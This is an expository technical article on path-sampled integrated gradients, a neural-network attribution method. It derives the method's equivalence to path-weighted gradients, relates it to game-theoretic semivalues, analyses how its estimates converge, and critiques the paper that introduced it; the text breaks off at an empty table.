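# Integrated gradients with baselines sampled along the path

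## What does it mean to sample baselines along the path?

Integrated gradients (IG) is a method for explaining the output of a machine-learning model, usually a neural network. It gives each part of an input, such as each pixel in a photograph, a number for its share in the output. It calculates these numbers by adding up the model's gradients along a straight line from a neutral reference input, the baseline, to the input being explained. Path-sampled integrated gradients (PS-IG), a variant that Kamalov, Thabtah, Sivaraj and Abdelhamid published in April 2026, picks many baselines at random from that line, applies IG from each one and averages the results.

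### From gradients to integrated gradients

Let F be the model, a function that takes n numbers x = (x₁, …, xₙ), called features, and returns one number. In an image classifier, the features are pixel intensities, and F(x) might be the probability that the network assigns to the label "dog". An attribution is a number that represents one feature's share of F(x). F alone does not determine the attributions, because infinitely many sets of n shares add up to F(x). Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) make this point in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* and describe how researchers narrow the choice by imposing requirements called axioms.

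The partial derivative ∂F/∂xᵢ is the rate at which the output changes when feature i alone changes a little, and the gradient is the list of all n partial derivatives. In a linear model, the derivatives are the coefficients, and practitioners routinely multiply each coefficient by its feature's value to see how much each feature contributed to a prediction. One could do the same for a network, using the gradient at x in place of the coefficients.

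Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) showed how this goes wrong in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, which introduced IG. Their example is a model with a single feature, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU returns its argument if that is positive and zero otherwise. The output climbs from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the slope is zero, so the gradient attributes nothing to the feature, even though moving it from 0 to 2 produced the whole output. A stretch where the output hardly changes is called saturation, and it occurs in networks too. Once a classifier gives "dog" a probability close to 1, small changes to the pixels barely move that probability.

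Sundararajan and colleagues got around this by looking at more than one point. When people blame an outcome on a cause, they tacitly compare it with a case in which the cause was absent, and the baseline x′ plays the part of that absence. For images they used a black picture, and for text an all-zero vector in place of the numbers that encode the words. They also advised users to check that the model's output at the baseline is close to zero. The points on the straight line from baseline to input are x′ + α(x − x′), where the path position α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. IG for feature i is

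IGᵢ(x; x′) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The integral is the average of feature i's derivative over the line, with every position counting equally. The factor in front is the distance feature i travels. In the one-feature model with baseline 0 and input 2, the slope is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second half, so the average is 1/2. The distance is 2, so the attribution is 1, which is the full change in output. IG attributions always sum to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness.

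A program usually cannot solve the integral exactly, so it sums the gradients at m evenly spaced points along the path. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps bring the result within 5% of the exact value, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a machine-translation network.

### An example with two features

Take F(x₁, x₂) = x₁²x₂, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1). The figures for this example, here and below, are hand calculations. The derivatives are 2x₁x₂ for the first feature and x₁² for the second. On the line both features equal α, so the derivatives become 2α² and α². Both features travel a distance of 1. Hence

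IG₁ = ∫₀¹ 2α² dα = 2/3 and IG₂ = ∫₀¹ α² dα = 1/3

and the two add up to 1, which is F(1, 1) − F(0, 0).

### Two complaints

IG's attributions depend heavily on the baseline the user picks. In the example, the points (1, 0) and (0, 1) also have output zero, so either would pass the near-zero check. Starting from (1, 0), only x₂ changes on the way to the input, so the attributions are 0 for x₁ and 1 for x₂. Starting from (0, 1), the attributions are reversed. A feature with the same value in the baseline and the input always gets zero, however much the model relies on it. Wang and colleagues describe how, for this reason, IG with a black baseline fails to highlight the body of a black object.

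*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020), an article in the journal Distill, treats the baseline as a hyperparameter, a setting that someone has to choose and justify. *FRInGe* (2026), a paper on another IG variant, warns that different baselines can produce qualitatively different explanations. A common response is to use expected gradients, which averages IG over baselines drawn from a data distribution.

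The other complaint is noise. Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues (2021) reported in *Guided Integrated Gradients* that IG on image models often gives spurious attributions to pixels in regions unrelated to the predicted class. This can happen where the output is flat along the line. At each position, the output changes at the rate Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∂F/∂xᵢ. This sum is close to zero where the output is flat, but its individual terms may still be large if the positive and negative ones cancel. IG adds up each feature's terms separately, so the amounts that cancel in the total remain in the individual attributions, and a long plateau can add a lot to them.

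Henry, Ruget and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Guided Integrated Gradient Method for Attribution*, argue that gradients from saturated regions overshadow the more meaningful ones, and they also object to the user-defined baseline. Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, say that integrating over a path averages out only some of the fluctuations. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, criticize the straight-line path because it adds fine texture to the image at the same rate as the main shapes. They replace it with a path that adds the shapes first.

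Scattered attributions may accurately describe a network that relies on scattered pixels, although most of this work assumes they are a fault of the method. Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms because no experiment they could think of could distinguish a fault in the model from a fault in the attribution method. A smoother map is therefore not automatically a better one, which matters for any variant promoted for reducing noise.

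### Moving the baseline along the line

PS-IG responds to both complaints with one change. Go back to x₁²x₂ and suppose that the baseline is some point (s, s) on the line instead of the origin. Each feature now has only the distance 1 − s left to travel, and IG averages the derivatives over the remaining stretch of the line, from position s to position 1. Distance times average is the integral over that stretch:

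IG₁ from (s, s) = ∫ₛ¹ 2α² dα = 2(1 − s³)/3

IG₂ from (s, s) = ∫ₛ¹ α² dα = (1 − s³)/3

| Baseline | Share of x₁ | Share of x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.667 | 0.333 | 1.000 |
| (0.25, 0.25) | 0.656 | 0.328 | 0.984 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.583 | 0.292 | 0.875 |
| (0.75, 0.75) | 0.385 | 0.193 | 0.578 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The closer the baseline is to the input, the less change in the output there is to explain. If s is picked at random, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely, three picks might be 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. They give x₁ shares of 0.661, 0.583 and 0.181, which average 0.475. As the number of picks grows, the average approaches 1/2, because the average of 1 − s³ from s = 0 to s = 1 is 3/4, and 3/4 of 2/3 is 1/2. For x₂ it approaches 1/4. These limits are the PS-IG attributions, compared with 2/3 and 1/3 for IG.

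The attributions sum to 3/4 instead of 1 because the function's output is already nonzero at most of the sampled baselines. The ratio between the features is still two to one because both of this function's derivatives grow as α² on the line. For other functions, the ratio can change.

The general definition uses three notions from probability. The area under a density p between two positions is the probability that s lands between them. The cumulative distribution function (CDF), written G(α), is the probability that s is at most α. An expectation, written E, is the average that repeated draws settle on, calculated by weighting each possible result by the density and integrating. In uniform sampling, p(s) = 1 everywhere and G(α) = α, so 30% of the draws fall in the first 30% of the line. With the density p(s) = 2s, positions near the input come up more often, and G(α) = α², so only 9% of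 the draws fall in that first 30%.

PS-IG for feature i is the expectation of IG over such baselines:

PS-IGᵢ(x) = E[IGᵢ(x; x′ + s(x − x′))] = ∫₀¹ p(s) × IGᵢ(x; x′ + s(x − x′)) ds

The attributions depend on the density. In the example, p(s) = 2s lowers them to 2/5 and 1/5, while p(s) = 2(1 − s), which favours baselines near the origin, gives 3/5 and 3/10. The user still has to supply the original baseline x′, since the line starts there.

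PS-IG randomizes the starting point of the path, so it computes a different quantity from plain IG however many draws one makes. It is easy to confuse with a method some programs use to estimate plain IG, which evaluates the gradient at random positions on the line instead of evenly spaced ones. Those programs use randomness only to compute the integral, so with enough draws they still arrive at 2/3 and 1/3.

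Taken literally, the definition is also expensive. Fifty baselines with fifty steps each come to 2,500 gradient calculations, against fifty for IG.

### The weighted predecessor

PS-IG grew out of a method that involved no sampling. Kamalov, Al Falasi and Thabtah (2025), in *Path-Weighted Integrated Gradients for Interpretable Dementia Classification*, proposed in September 2025 to keep the fixed baseline and multiply each gradient by a weight that depends on its path position. Path-weighted integrated gradients (PWIG) is

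PWIGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ g(α) ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

where g is any continuous function that is never negative. With g(α) = 1 it is IG again. Kamalov and colleagues gave several reasons for wanting the extra freedom. A user could concentrate on gradients near the input to see what completes a prediction, or on those near the baseline to see how it begins to form. A low weight could damp a stretch of the line on which the model behaves erratically, as it may when the intermediate points are unrealistic mixtures unlike anything in the training data. They also suggested that weights could bring out how a feature's importance changes along the path, for instance in time-series models. In exchange they accepted that the attributions no longer sum to the change in output.

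Kamalov and colleagues tested the method on a dementia classifier, a convolutional network they trained on brain scans from the public OASIS-1 collection. The network sorted the scans into four classes (non-demented, very mild, mild and moderate dementia) and reached 99.80% accuracy on the validation set. They computed the attributions with a 50-step sum and the weight g(α) = exp(α), which rises from 1 at the baseline to about 2.72 at the input. On x₁²x₂ this weight would give attributions of about 1.44 and 0.72, more than twice what IG gives. The overall scale did not matter in the brain maps, because they normalised the scores. They also clipped the scores at the 60th and 95th percentiles.

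The only results are PWIG maps, shown in one figure, for scans from the four classes. Kamalov and colleagues judge that the highlighted regions agree with clinical markers of dementia, while the maps of non-demented subjects look more diffuse. They report no numerical score and show no IG maps of the same scans for comparison. The clipping makes the maps even harder to interpret, because it sets the lowest 60% of scores to one value and the highest 5% to another, which would remove a lot of speckle from the output of any attribution method. So the experiment shows that PWIG can produce plausible maps, but it is hardly evidence that the exponential weight improved them.

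It also leaves open how to choose g. Kamalov and colleagues chose exp(α) because it gives more weight to gradients near the input, but many other increasing functions do too. PS-IG partly answers this question, because the user chooses how to sample baselines and that choice determines the weight.

### The four claims

Kamalov, Thabtah, Sivaraj and Abdelhamid make four claims for the method:

- **Equivalence.** PS-IG equals PWIG, provided that the weight g(α) is the CDF G(α) of the sampling density.
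- **Faster convergence.** Because of the equivalence, a program can skip the random draws and compute one weighted sum over evenly spaced positions. For smooth models the error then shrinks in proportion to 1/m, where m is the number of steps, while the error of random sampling shrinks in proportion to 1/√m. Halving the error takes twice the work in one case and four times the work in the other.
- **Lower variance.** If one models each gradient as a signal plus random noise, the noise makes the attribution vary. Under uniform sampling, PS-IG is supposed to cut that variance to one third of its value for IG.
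- **Preserved axioms.** PS-IG keeps important formal properties of IG, among them linearity (the attributions of a weighted sum of two models are the same weighted sum of their attributions) and implementation invariance (two networks that compute the same function get the same attributions).

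## Why does sampling baselines amount to weighting gradients, and when must the two match?

The sampled baselines all lie on one line, and the path from each to the input runs along that line, so the paths overlap. The share of paths that contain a given gradient rises from very few near the original baseline to nearly all near the input. Averaging IG over many baselines is therefore equivalent to computing IG once and multiplying each gradient by that share. Kamalov, Thabtah and colleagues (2026) state this as a theorem, with a short proof, in *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients*.

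### The proof

If hᵢ(α) is the model's derivative with respect to feature i at path position α, and dᵢ = xᵢ − x′ᵢ is the feature's full displacement, then IG from the original baseline is dᵢ × ∫₀¹ hᵢ(α) dα.

Now start from the baseline at position s. The displacement shrinks to (1 − s)dᵢ, because only the fraction 1 − s of the line is left. The gradients also come from different places: a point that lies a fraction u of the way from the new baseline to the input has position s + u(1 − s) on the original line. If s = 0.5, for example, the halfway point of the shorter path is at position 0.75. So

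IGᵢ from s = (1 − s) dᵢ × ∫₀¹ hᵢ(s + u(1 − s)) du

The next step is to integrate over the position α = s + u(1 − s) instead of u. As u goes from 0 to 1, α goes from s to 1, and a small step du corresponds to a step dα = (1 − s) du. The factor 1 − s in front of the integral turns du into dα, which leaves

IGᵢ from s = dᵢ × ∫ₛ¹ hᵢ(α) dα

This is the original integral with its beginning cut off. The displacement in front is the full one again.

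Kamalov and colleagues correctly note that α runs from s to 1, but then mistakenly write the integral with 0 as its lower limit. With that limit, every baseline on the line would give the same attributions, and PS-IG would be identical to IG. In the example x₁²x₂, the baseline (0.5, 0.5) would give x₁ an attribution of 0.667 instead of 0.583. The next line of the proof uses s as the lower limit, so the error does not affect the theorem.

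What remains is to average over s:

PS-IGᵢ = dᵢ × ∫₀¹ p(s) [∫ₛ¹ hᵢ(α) dα] ds

The double integral covers all pairs (s, α) in which the baseline position s is no greater than the gradient position α. On a square with s on the horizontal axis and α on the vertical one, these pairs fill the triangle above the diagonal. The formula adds up the triangle in columns, taking each baseline in turn and collecting the gradients ahead of it. Adding it up in rows gives the same total. For each gradient one then collects the baselines behind it, and since hᵢ(α) does not depend on s, the inner integral is just ∫₀^α p(s) ds. That is G(α), the probability that the baseline lies at or before α. Hence

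PS-IGᵢ = dᵢ × ∫₀¹ G(α) hᵢ(α) dα

Fubini's theorem permits the change of order whenever the gradients on the line are bounded, as they are in a network built from ReLUs. These gradients jump where the line crosses a kink, but isolated jumps do not change the integral.

The formula also holds for a finite number of draws. Kamalov and colleagues remark that one only has to replace G(α) with the fraction of drawn baselines that lie at or before α. For the draws 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, this fraction is 0 up to position 0.2, then 1/3 up to 0.5, 2/3 up to 0.9 and 1 from there on. Multiplying x₁'s derivative 2α² by this fraction and integrating gives 0.475, the same as averaging the three separate attributions. Someone who wants to keep fifty random baselines can therefore use fifty gradients instead of 2,500, weighting each by the fraction of baselines at or before its position.

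The extra baselines in PS-IG therefore add no gradients from points that IG leaves out, so any advantage over IG must come from giving late gradients more weight than early ones. Expected gradients (EG) draws its baselines from a dataset, and each baseline has its own line to the input, which adds gradients from elsewhere in the input space. Kamalov and colleagues describe PS-IG as the special case of EG in which all baselines lie on one line. This is formally correct, but under that restriction the baselines are no longer informative about more than one reference point.

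### Weights for particular densities

The table lists the weights for several ways of drawing baselines. The weight mass is the integral of the weight over the line. The last column is the sum of the two attributions for x₁²x₂ between (0, 0) and (1, 1). This sum depends only on the path derivative, which is the rate at which the output changes along the line. Here the path derivative is 2α² + α² = 3α².

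| Where the baselines fall | Density p(s) | Weight G(α) | Weight mass | Sum for x₁²x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at position 0 | point mass | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Mostly early | 2(1 − s) | 2α − α² | 2/3 | 0.9 |
| Evenly over the line | 1 | α | 1/2 | 0.75 |
| All at position 0.5 | point mass | 0 before 0.5, then 1 | 1/2 | 0.875 |
| Mostly late | 2s | α² | 1/3 | 0.6 |
| Evenly over the last tenth | 10 above 0.9 | 0 up to 0.9, then 10α − 9 | 0.05 | 0.14 |

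If the baseline distribution is a point mass, every draw has the same position. If that position is 0, the method is ordinary IG; otherwise it is IG on a truncated path.

The weight mass equals 1 minus the average baseline position, because it is the average fraction of the line that lies between the baseline and the input. Uniform sampling and a fixed baseline at 0.5 therefore have the same mass, but they give different attributions for x₁²x₂. Uniform sampling spreads its weight over the whole line, while the fixed baseline puts all of it in the second half, where the function's derivatives are larger.

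The sum in the last row is small because each path is short. Dividing it by the weight mass gives 0.14/0.05, or about 2.8. As the stretch of sampled baselines shrinks towards the input, this rescaled sum approaches 3, the path derivative at the input, and each feature's rescaled attribution approaches its gradient at the input times its displacement. A user can therefore go from IG to gradient times displacement, a much older method, by moving the density from one end of the line to the other.

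Saturation distorts attributions most at that second endpoint. In the one-feature model f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which is flat on the second half of the line from 0 to 2, uniform PS-IG lowers the attribution from IG's 1 to 0.25, or 0.5 after division by the weight mass. Sampling with density 2s gives 1/12, or 0.25 after division. Baselines in the last tenth of the line give zero, as does the plain gradient at x = 2, and rescaling cannot make that attribution nonzero.

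### Which weights can arise?

Every PS-IG weight G(α) is a cumulative probability, so it never decreases as α increases, and it equals 1 at the input because every baseline lies at or before that position. Conversely, any weight with these two properties determines a rule for sampling baselines. Its slope is the density of baselines where it rises smoothly, and the height of any jump is the probability of drawing that exact position.

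Kamalov and colleagues describe the same class but add the condition that the weight must start at 0. This is true when baseline positions are drawn from a density, because a density gives no single position a positive probability. But the condition excludes ordinary IG, whose weight is 1 from the start. Allowing point masses removes the condition and includes IG in the family.

A baseline sampled at the input itself contributes zero to every attribution. If a fair coin decides between the original baseline and the input, the average attribution is therefore half of IG. This corresponds to weighting the gradients by 1/2 everywhere on the path except at the last position, where the weight jumps to 1. The weight at a single position doesn't affect the integral, so any nondecreasing weight between 0 and 1 gives the same attributions as sampling baselines from some distribution along the path.

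Path-weighted integrated gradients (PWIG) allows a wider range of weights, which may fall as well as rise and may end at any value. The weight exp(α), which Kamalov and colleagues used in the 2025 dementia paper, ends at e instead of 1, so it is not a cumulative probability. Dividing it by e gives exp(α − 1), which starts at 1/e and ends at 1. The corresponding sampling rule uses the original baseline with probability 1/e, about 37%, and otherwise draws a position from the rest of the line, where the density is exp(s − 1). The published brain maps therefore differ from PS-IG maps only by a factor of e, which normalisation removed.

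The brain maps are also closer to IG than maps from uniform sampling would be. Rescaled to a weight mass of 1, the exponential weight runs from 0.58 at the baseline to 1.58 at the input, whereas the weight from uniform sampling runs from 0 to 2. The brain maps therefore do not test uniform PS-IG.

PS-IG does not suit some of the uses that Kamalov and colleagues proposed for PWIG. Concentrating on gradients near the baseline requires a decreasing weight, and damping an erratic stretch in the middle of the path requires a weight that dips there. Moving the baseline alone cannot produce either weight.

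### Sampling the far end instead

Decreasing weights do have a sampling interpretation, although Kamalov and colleagues do not discuss it. The derivation is short. Keep the original baseline fixed and draw the point to be explained, at position t, from the density p. IG for that point is dᵢ × ∫₀ᵗ hᵢ(α) dα. The gradient at α now counts only when t lies beyond it, which happens with probability 1 − G(α). The average is

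dᵢ × ∫₀¹ (1 − G(α)) hᵢ(α) dα

This average and PS-IG add up to IG for each feature, because the weights G and 1 − G add up to 1. The same is true for each draw, because cutting the line at s splits the integral into the part before s and the part after it. For x₁²x₂ with uniform draws, sampling the far end gives 1/6 and 1/12, and PS-IG gives 1/2 and 1/4, which add up to IG's 2/3 and 1/3. In the saturating model, the split is 0.75 to 0.25. The part of IG that PS-IG leaves out can therefore be computed from the same gradients.

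Sampling both the baseline and the explained point gives other weight shapes. Suppose we draw two positions uniformly along the line, use the smaller as the baseline and explain the point at the larger. The gradient at α then counts if one draw falls below α and the other above it, which has probability 2α(1 − α). This weight is highest in the middle of the line. Subtracting the resulting attributions from IG leaves a weight that dips there. Sampling can therefore account for the weight that would suppress an erratic middle stretch, but only if the explained point moves as well as the baseline.

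### The same integrals in game theory

Game theorists studied weighted integrals of this kind long before anyone applied them to neural networks. A cooperative game assigns a worth to every group of players, and a value is a rule that gives each player a number for their part in the game. The best-known value, the Shapley value, satisfies an axiom called efficiency, which requires the players' numbers to add up to the worth of the full group minus that of the empty group.

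Guillermo Owen extended such games from groups to probabilities. If player j joins with probability xⱼ, independently of the others, the expected worth is a smooth function f(x₁, …, xₙ). By Owen's theorem, which *Leverage-Enhanced Sampling Owen Method for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) presents in this form, player i's Shapley value is

∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(t, …, t) dt

This is IG applied to f, where the baseline is nobody joining and the input is everybody joining. The derivative at t is the expected amount that player i adds when each of the others joins with probability t.

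In *Value Theory Without Efficiency*, Dubey, Neyman and Weber (1979) studied the rules that satisfy all the requirements except possibly efficiency, which they called semivalues. They proved that each semivalue corresponds to exactly one probability distribution over t, which replaces the even weighting in the integral. For games with a continuum of players, each too small to matter alone, they showed that the possible weights are exactly the bounded, non-negative functions with integral 1. These are PWIG weights rescaled to have integral 1, and the nondecreasing ones are the rescaled PS-IG weights.

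*Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists familiar members of the family. The uniform distribution gives the Shapley value, a point mass gives a weighted Banzhaf value, and beta distributions give the Beta Shapley values. Uniform PS-IG has the rescaled weight 2t, which is the density of a beta distribution, so on a function like Owen's f it equals half a Beta Shapley value.

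The comparison makes it easier to see what a rising weight favours. Consider a model with six features,

F = x₁x₂x₃ + 1 − (1 − x₄)(1 − x₅)(1 − x₆)

and let all of them go from 0 to 1. The first three features produce an output of 1 only if all of them are present. For the last three, any one is enough. IG treats the six alike and gives each 1/3. On the line, each of the first three has the derivative α² and each of the last three has (1 − α)². Weighting by α gives 1/4 to each of the first three and 1/12 to each of the last three, so a tie becomes a ratio of three to one.

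A feature that can act alone has most of its effect early in the path, while the other features are still nearly absent, whereas a feature that completes a combination has its effect late. Uniform sampling of baselines therefore favours features that work together over features that can replace one another. Sampling the far end of the path uniformly does the opposite. Uniform baseline sampling may suit a user who wants to know what completes a prediction, but it does not suit one who wants to find every feature that would have been sufficient by itself.

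Li and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which Beta Shapley and weighted Banzhaf values often did better than the Shapley value in downstream tasks. These results count against treating even weighting as the only sensible choice, but they don't support rising weights in particular, since the family also contains falling ones.

The distribution behind a semivalue determines where to take the derivatives, while the density in PS-IG determines where the paths begin. With a point mass at 0.5, a semivalue therefore uses only the derivative at 0.5, while PS-IG uses all the derivatives from 0.5 onwards.

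### Matching the weight to the draws

A program for PS-IG can involve two densities, the density p of baselines and the density q of the positions where it evaluates gradients, and confusing them gives wrong attributions. The program multiplies each gradient by some factor and averages the products. The result is right if q(α) times the average factor at α equals G(α). The factor should be G(α) itself only when q(α) = 1, as it is for evenly spaced positions.

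The sum of the attributions for x₁²x₂ shows what happens otherwise. For uniformly sampled baselines, the correct sum is 3/4. The table gives the value, calculated by hand, that each procedure converges to as the number of gradients grows.

| Where the program takes gradients | Factor | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly over the line | α | 0.75 |
| Evenly over the line | 1, the density p | 1 |
| With density 2α | α | 1.2 |
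| With density 2α | α/(2α) = 1/2 | 0.75 |
| At a random point between a random baseline s and the input | 1 − s | 0.75 |
| At a random point between a random baseline s and the input | 1 | 1.83 |

In the second row, the program weights the gradients by the density of baselines when it should use the cumulative probability. With uniform sampling this mistake is hard to detect, because the program returns ordinary IG, whose attributions add up to the full change in output. A programmer who checks for completeness might even conclude that the program is correct. The mistake would be more obvious with p(s) = 2s, because weighting by 2α gives a sum of 1.5, while the correct sum is 0.6 and the full change in output is only 1.

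The program in the third row counts the preference for late positions twice, because it draws them more often and also gives them more weight. The effective weight is α × 2α = 2α², and the sum is ∫₀¹ 2α² × 3α² dα = 6/5. More draws only bring its estimate closer to this wrong value.

Dividing the weight by q, which statisticians call importance sampling, fixes the problem, as the fourth row shows. Positions that come up twice as often count half as much, so the choice of q no longer affects the average. The only requirement is that q be positive wherever the weighted gradient is not zero, since no factor can make up for a position that the program never visits. For q(α) = 2α the factor is constant, so the program can draw two uniform random numbers, evaluate the gradient at the larger one, multiply by half the displacement, and average over many repetitions.

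The last two rows use a procedure familiar from EG. In *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019) wrote EG as one expectation over two random quantities, a baseline from the data and a uniform position on the line from that baseline to the input. A program can then compute one gradient per baseline instead of a full integral. They needed to reduce computation because they used attributions during training, where a single draw for each mini-batch was enough. In *Causal Integrated Gradients*, Michiels, Ismail and colleagues (2026) explain that one position per baseline works well for EG because the displacement along a straight line is constant and known exactly, so only the gradient varies from one position to another.

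Applied to PS-IG, the procedure is to draw s from p, choose a uniformly random point between s and the input, and multiply its gradient by the remaining displacement (1 − s)dᵢ. Although p is uniform here, the gradient positions are not. A baseline at s spreads them over a stretch of length 1 − s, which gives them a density of 1/(1 − s) on that stretch. Adding up the contributions of all baselines behind α gives

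q(α) = ∫₀^α 1/(1 − s) ds = −ln(1 − α)

At α = 0.9 this density is 2.30, far above the gradient's correct weight of 0.9. But most of the paths sampled there are short, with an average remaining distance of 0.39, so the product is 0.9, as the theorem requires. A program that multiplies by the full displacement dᵢ instead of the remaining distance gets 11/6, or about 1.83. A program that samples baselines must not also apply G, because the sampling already produces it.

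The same rule applies when the positions aren't random. Some programs save time by spacing their steps unevenly. *Non-Uniform Interpolation in Integrated Gradients for Low-Latency Explainable-AI* (2023) does this for IG by dividing the line into intervals and taking smaller steps where the class probability changes sharply. *Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023) also concentrates steps where the output changes, but it computes a differently weighted integral. RiemannOpt, the method in *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation* (2024), chooses the positions in advance for a whole dataset. On ImageNet, an image collection, the best positions were roughly the same for every image. A schedule tuned for IG may not suit PS-IG, however, because PS-IG gives the early gradients little weight and can therefore sample them sparsely.

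With uneven steps, each weighted gradient must be multiplied by the length of its step instead of divided by q. Suppose a program covers the first half of the line with one step and the second half with four, and takes the gradient in the middle of each step. For x₁²x₂ with the weight α, multiplying by the step lengths gives 0.72, and the result approaches 0.75 as the steps become finer. A plain average of the five weighted gradients gives 1.13, and it approaches 1.14 if the program adds steps in the same proportion of one to four.

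## How quickly do the estimates converge?

PS-IG can use the same gradients as ordinary IG, with different weights. Its estimation error, the gap between the computed and exact attributions, depends on where the program takes the gradients and how it adds them up. Kamalov and colleagues claim that with m gradients this error shrinks as 1/√m for random sampling and as 1/m for evenly spaced sums, which is correct for smooth models. But ordinary IG already has the 1/m rate, so the improvement is only over random sampling. With about ten gradients, the procedure with the better rate can still be less accurate.

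### What each procedure costs

Nearly all the computing time goes into gradients, each of which takes a forward and a backward pass through the network. The table lists the main ways to compute uniform PS-IG for feature i, whose displacement is dᵢ.

| Procedure | What the program averages | Gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Full path integral per baseline | IG from each of B random baselines, with K steps each | B × K |
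| One path point per baseline | Gradient at a random point between a random baseline s and the input, times (1 − s)dᵢ | m |
| Positions drawn in proportion to the weight | Gradient at a random position with density 2α, times dᵢ/2 | m |
| Uniform random positions | Gradient at a uniform position α, times αdᵢ | m |
| Evenly spaced sum | Gradient at a fixed position α, times αdᵢ | m |

Kamalov and colleagues describe random sampling only with a full path integral for each baseline. A program can avoid most of that computation by reusing one set of gradients for every baseline. With a million baselines, the fraction of baselines at or before each position is practically G(α), so the program may as well use G(α) from the start.

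### Random draws

Each random draw equals the exact value plus an error that is zero on average. If a single draw has variance V, the average of m independent draws has variance V/m. Its typical error, meaning the square root of the average squared error over many repetitions, is therefore √(V/m). This 1/√m rate requires only that V be finite, so it holds even when the gradients are discontinuous.

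The procedures share this rate but differ in V. In the earlier example of x₁²x₂ between (0, 0) and (1, 1), the path derivative is 3α² and the PS-IG attributions sum to 0.75. The figures here are hand calculations. The IG attributions from a baseline at s sum to 1 − s³, which has variance 1/7 − 1/16 = 0.080 when s is uniform. Averaging over ten such baselines, with each path integral computed exactly, gives a typical error of 0.09. With one random path point per baseline instead, V rises to 0.295 and the typical error for ten gradients is 0.17.

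Drawing positions with density 2α does better, with V = 0.1875 and an error of 0.14. Uniform positions do worst, with V = 0.723 and an error of 0.27, because the program computes as many gradients near the beginning of the line, where the weight is close to zero, as near the end. Individual results range from 0 to 3 with uniform positions and from 0 to 1.5 with density 2α.

The best density would be proportional to the size of the weighted gradient. Here that density is 4α³, and every draw from it would give exactly 0.75. But using it requires knowing the gradients in advance, and in most models each feature would need a different density. Drawing in proportion to the weight alone is practical because the weight is known in advance.

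### Evenly spaced sums

Kamalov and colleagues' deterministic estimate takes the gradients at positions 1/m, 2/m, …, 1, multiplies each by G and averages them. It replaces the area under the weighted gradient with m rectangles, each as high as the curve at the rectangle's right edge. Where the curve rises, the rectangle is too large by roughly a triangle of width 1/m whose height is the rise over that step. Adding up the triangles adds up the rises, so the intermediate values cancel. What remains is

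error ≈ [G(1)h(1) − G(0)h(0)]/(2m) = h(1)/(2m)

where h is the integrand without its weight, and the last step uses G(0) = 0 and G(1) = 1. For a single feature, h(1) is its gradient at the input times its displacement. The right-endpoint sum therefore moves each attribution towards gradient times displacement, the method that breaks down under saturation.

In the example, h(1) = 3, so ten steps should give an error of about 0.15. The actual sum is 0.9075, which is 0.1575 too high. Ordinary IG has a similar error with the same positions, giving 1.155 instead of 1.

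The two methods differ more on a linear model, where the gradients are constant. IG's sum is then exact for any number of steps, while the PS-IG sum gives (m + 1)/(2m) times the change in output instead of half, which is 10% too much with ten steps and 1% with a hundred. When Michiels and colleagues explain a linear regression model on their synthetic benchmark with 100 steps, the sum of IG's attributions differs from the change in output by less than one part in ten million.

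Either of two small changes to the sum removes most of the error. Halving the last term cancels h(1)/(2m) and brings the example to 0.7575. This is the trapezoidal rule, which normally also needs the gradient at position 0, but here that gradient has weight zero. Taking the gradient at the midpoint of each step instead gives 0.74625. For both rules, the error of a smooth model shrinks in proportion to 1/m², so doubling the number of steps divides it by four.

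More elaborate rules fit a polynomial to the curve. *Explainable Learning with Gaussian Processes* (2024), a paper on a type of model whose attributions can be calculated exactly, compares several rules with the exact attributions on a wine dataset. It counts function evaluations as well as segments of the line, because Simpson's rule uses additional points inside each segment.

Gauss–Legendre quadrature takes its unevenly spaced positions from a published table. With m positions, it integrates every polynomial of degree up to 2m − 1 exactly. The weighted path derivative in the example is 3α³, so two gradients, at positions 0.211 and 0.789, give exactly 0.75. Feng, Yang and colleagues (2026) designed a network around this property in *A Polynomial Architecture—Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann—Shapley Attribution in GNNs*. They replaced its ReLUs and normalization layers with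 polynomial or linear operations, so with L polynomial blocks the gradient on the line has degree at most 2ᴸ − 1. This makes 2ᴸ⁻¹ positions enough for exact IG of the raw class score. Uniform PS-IG would need one more, because the weight α raises the degree by one.

The integration rule can also include the weight. If the gradient changes linearly along the line, as it does in any quadratic model, a single gradient, taken at position 2/3 and multiplied by half the displacement, gives the exact PS-IG attribution.

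### The published test and a less favourable one

Kamalov and colleagues tested the convergence rates on one function of three variables, σ(10(x̄ − 0.5)), where x̄ is the mean of the variables and σ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. They treated the result of a 100,000-step computation as the true value and plotted the mean squared error against the number of gradients. The deterministic estimate's error fell faster than that of random sampling and was several orders of magnitude smaller for the same number of gradients. They do not say which kind of random sampling they used.

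This function suits the right-endpoint sum very well. Kamalov and colleagues do not specify the line's endpoints, but if it runs from all zeros to all ones, the path derivative peaks at 2.5 in the middle and is only 0.066 at the input, so h(1)/(2m) is tiny. The table compares the sigmoid with x₁²x₂, whose path derivative is largest at the input. The errors are hand calculations for the sum of the attributions, and ± marks the typical error of a random procedure.

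| Procedure | Gradients | Error on x₁²x₂ (exact sum 0.75) | Error on the sigmoid (exact sum 0.493) |
|---|---|---|---|
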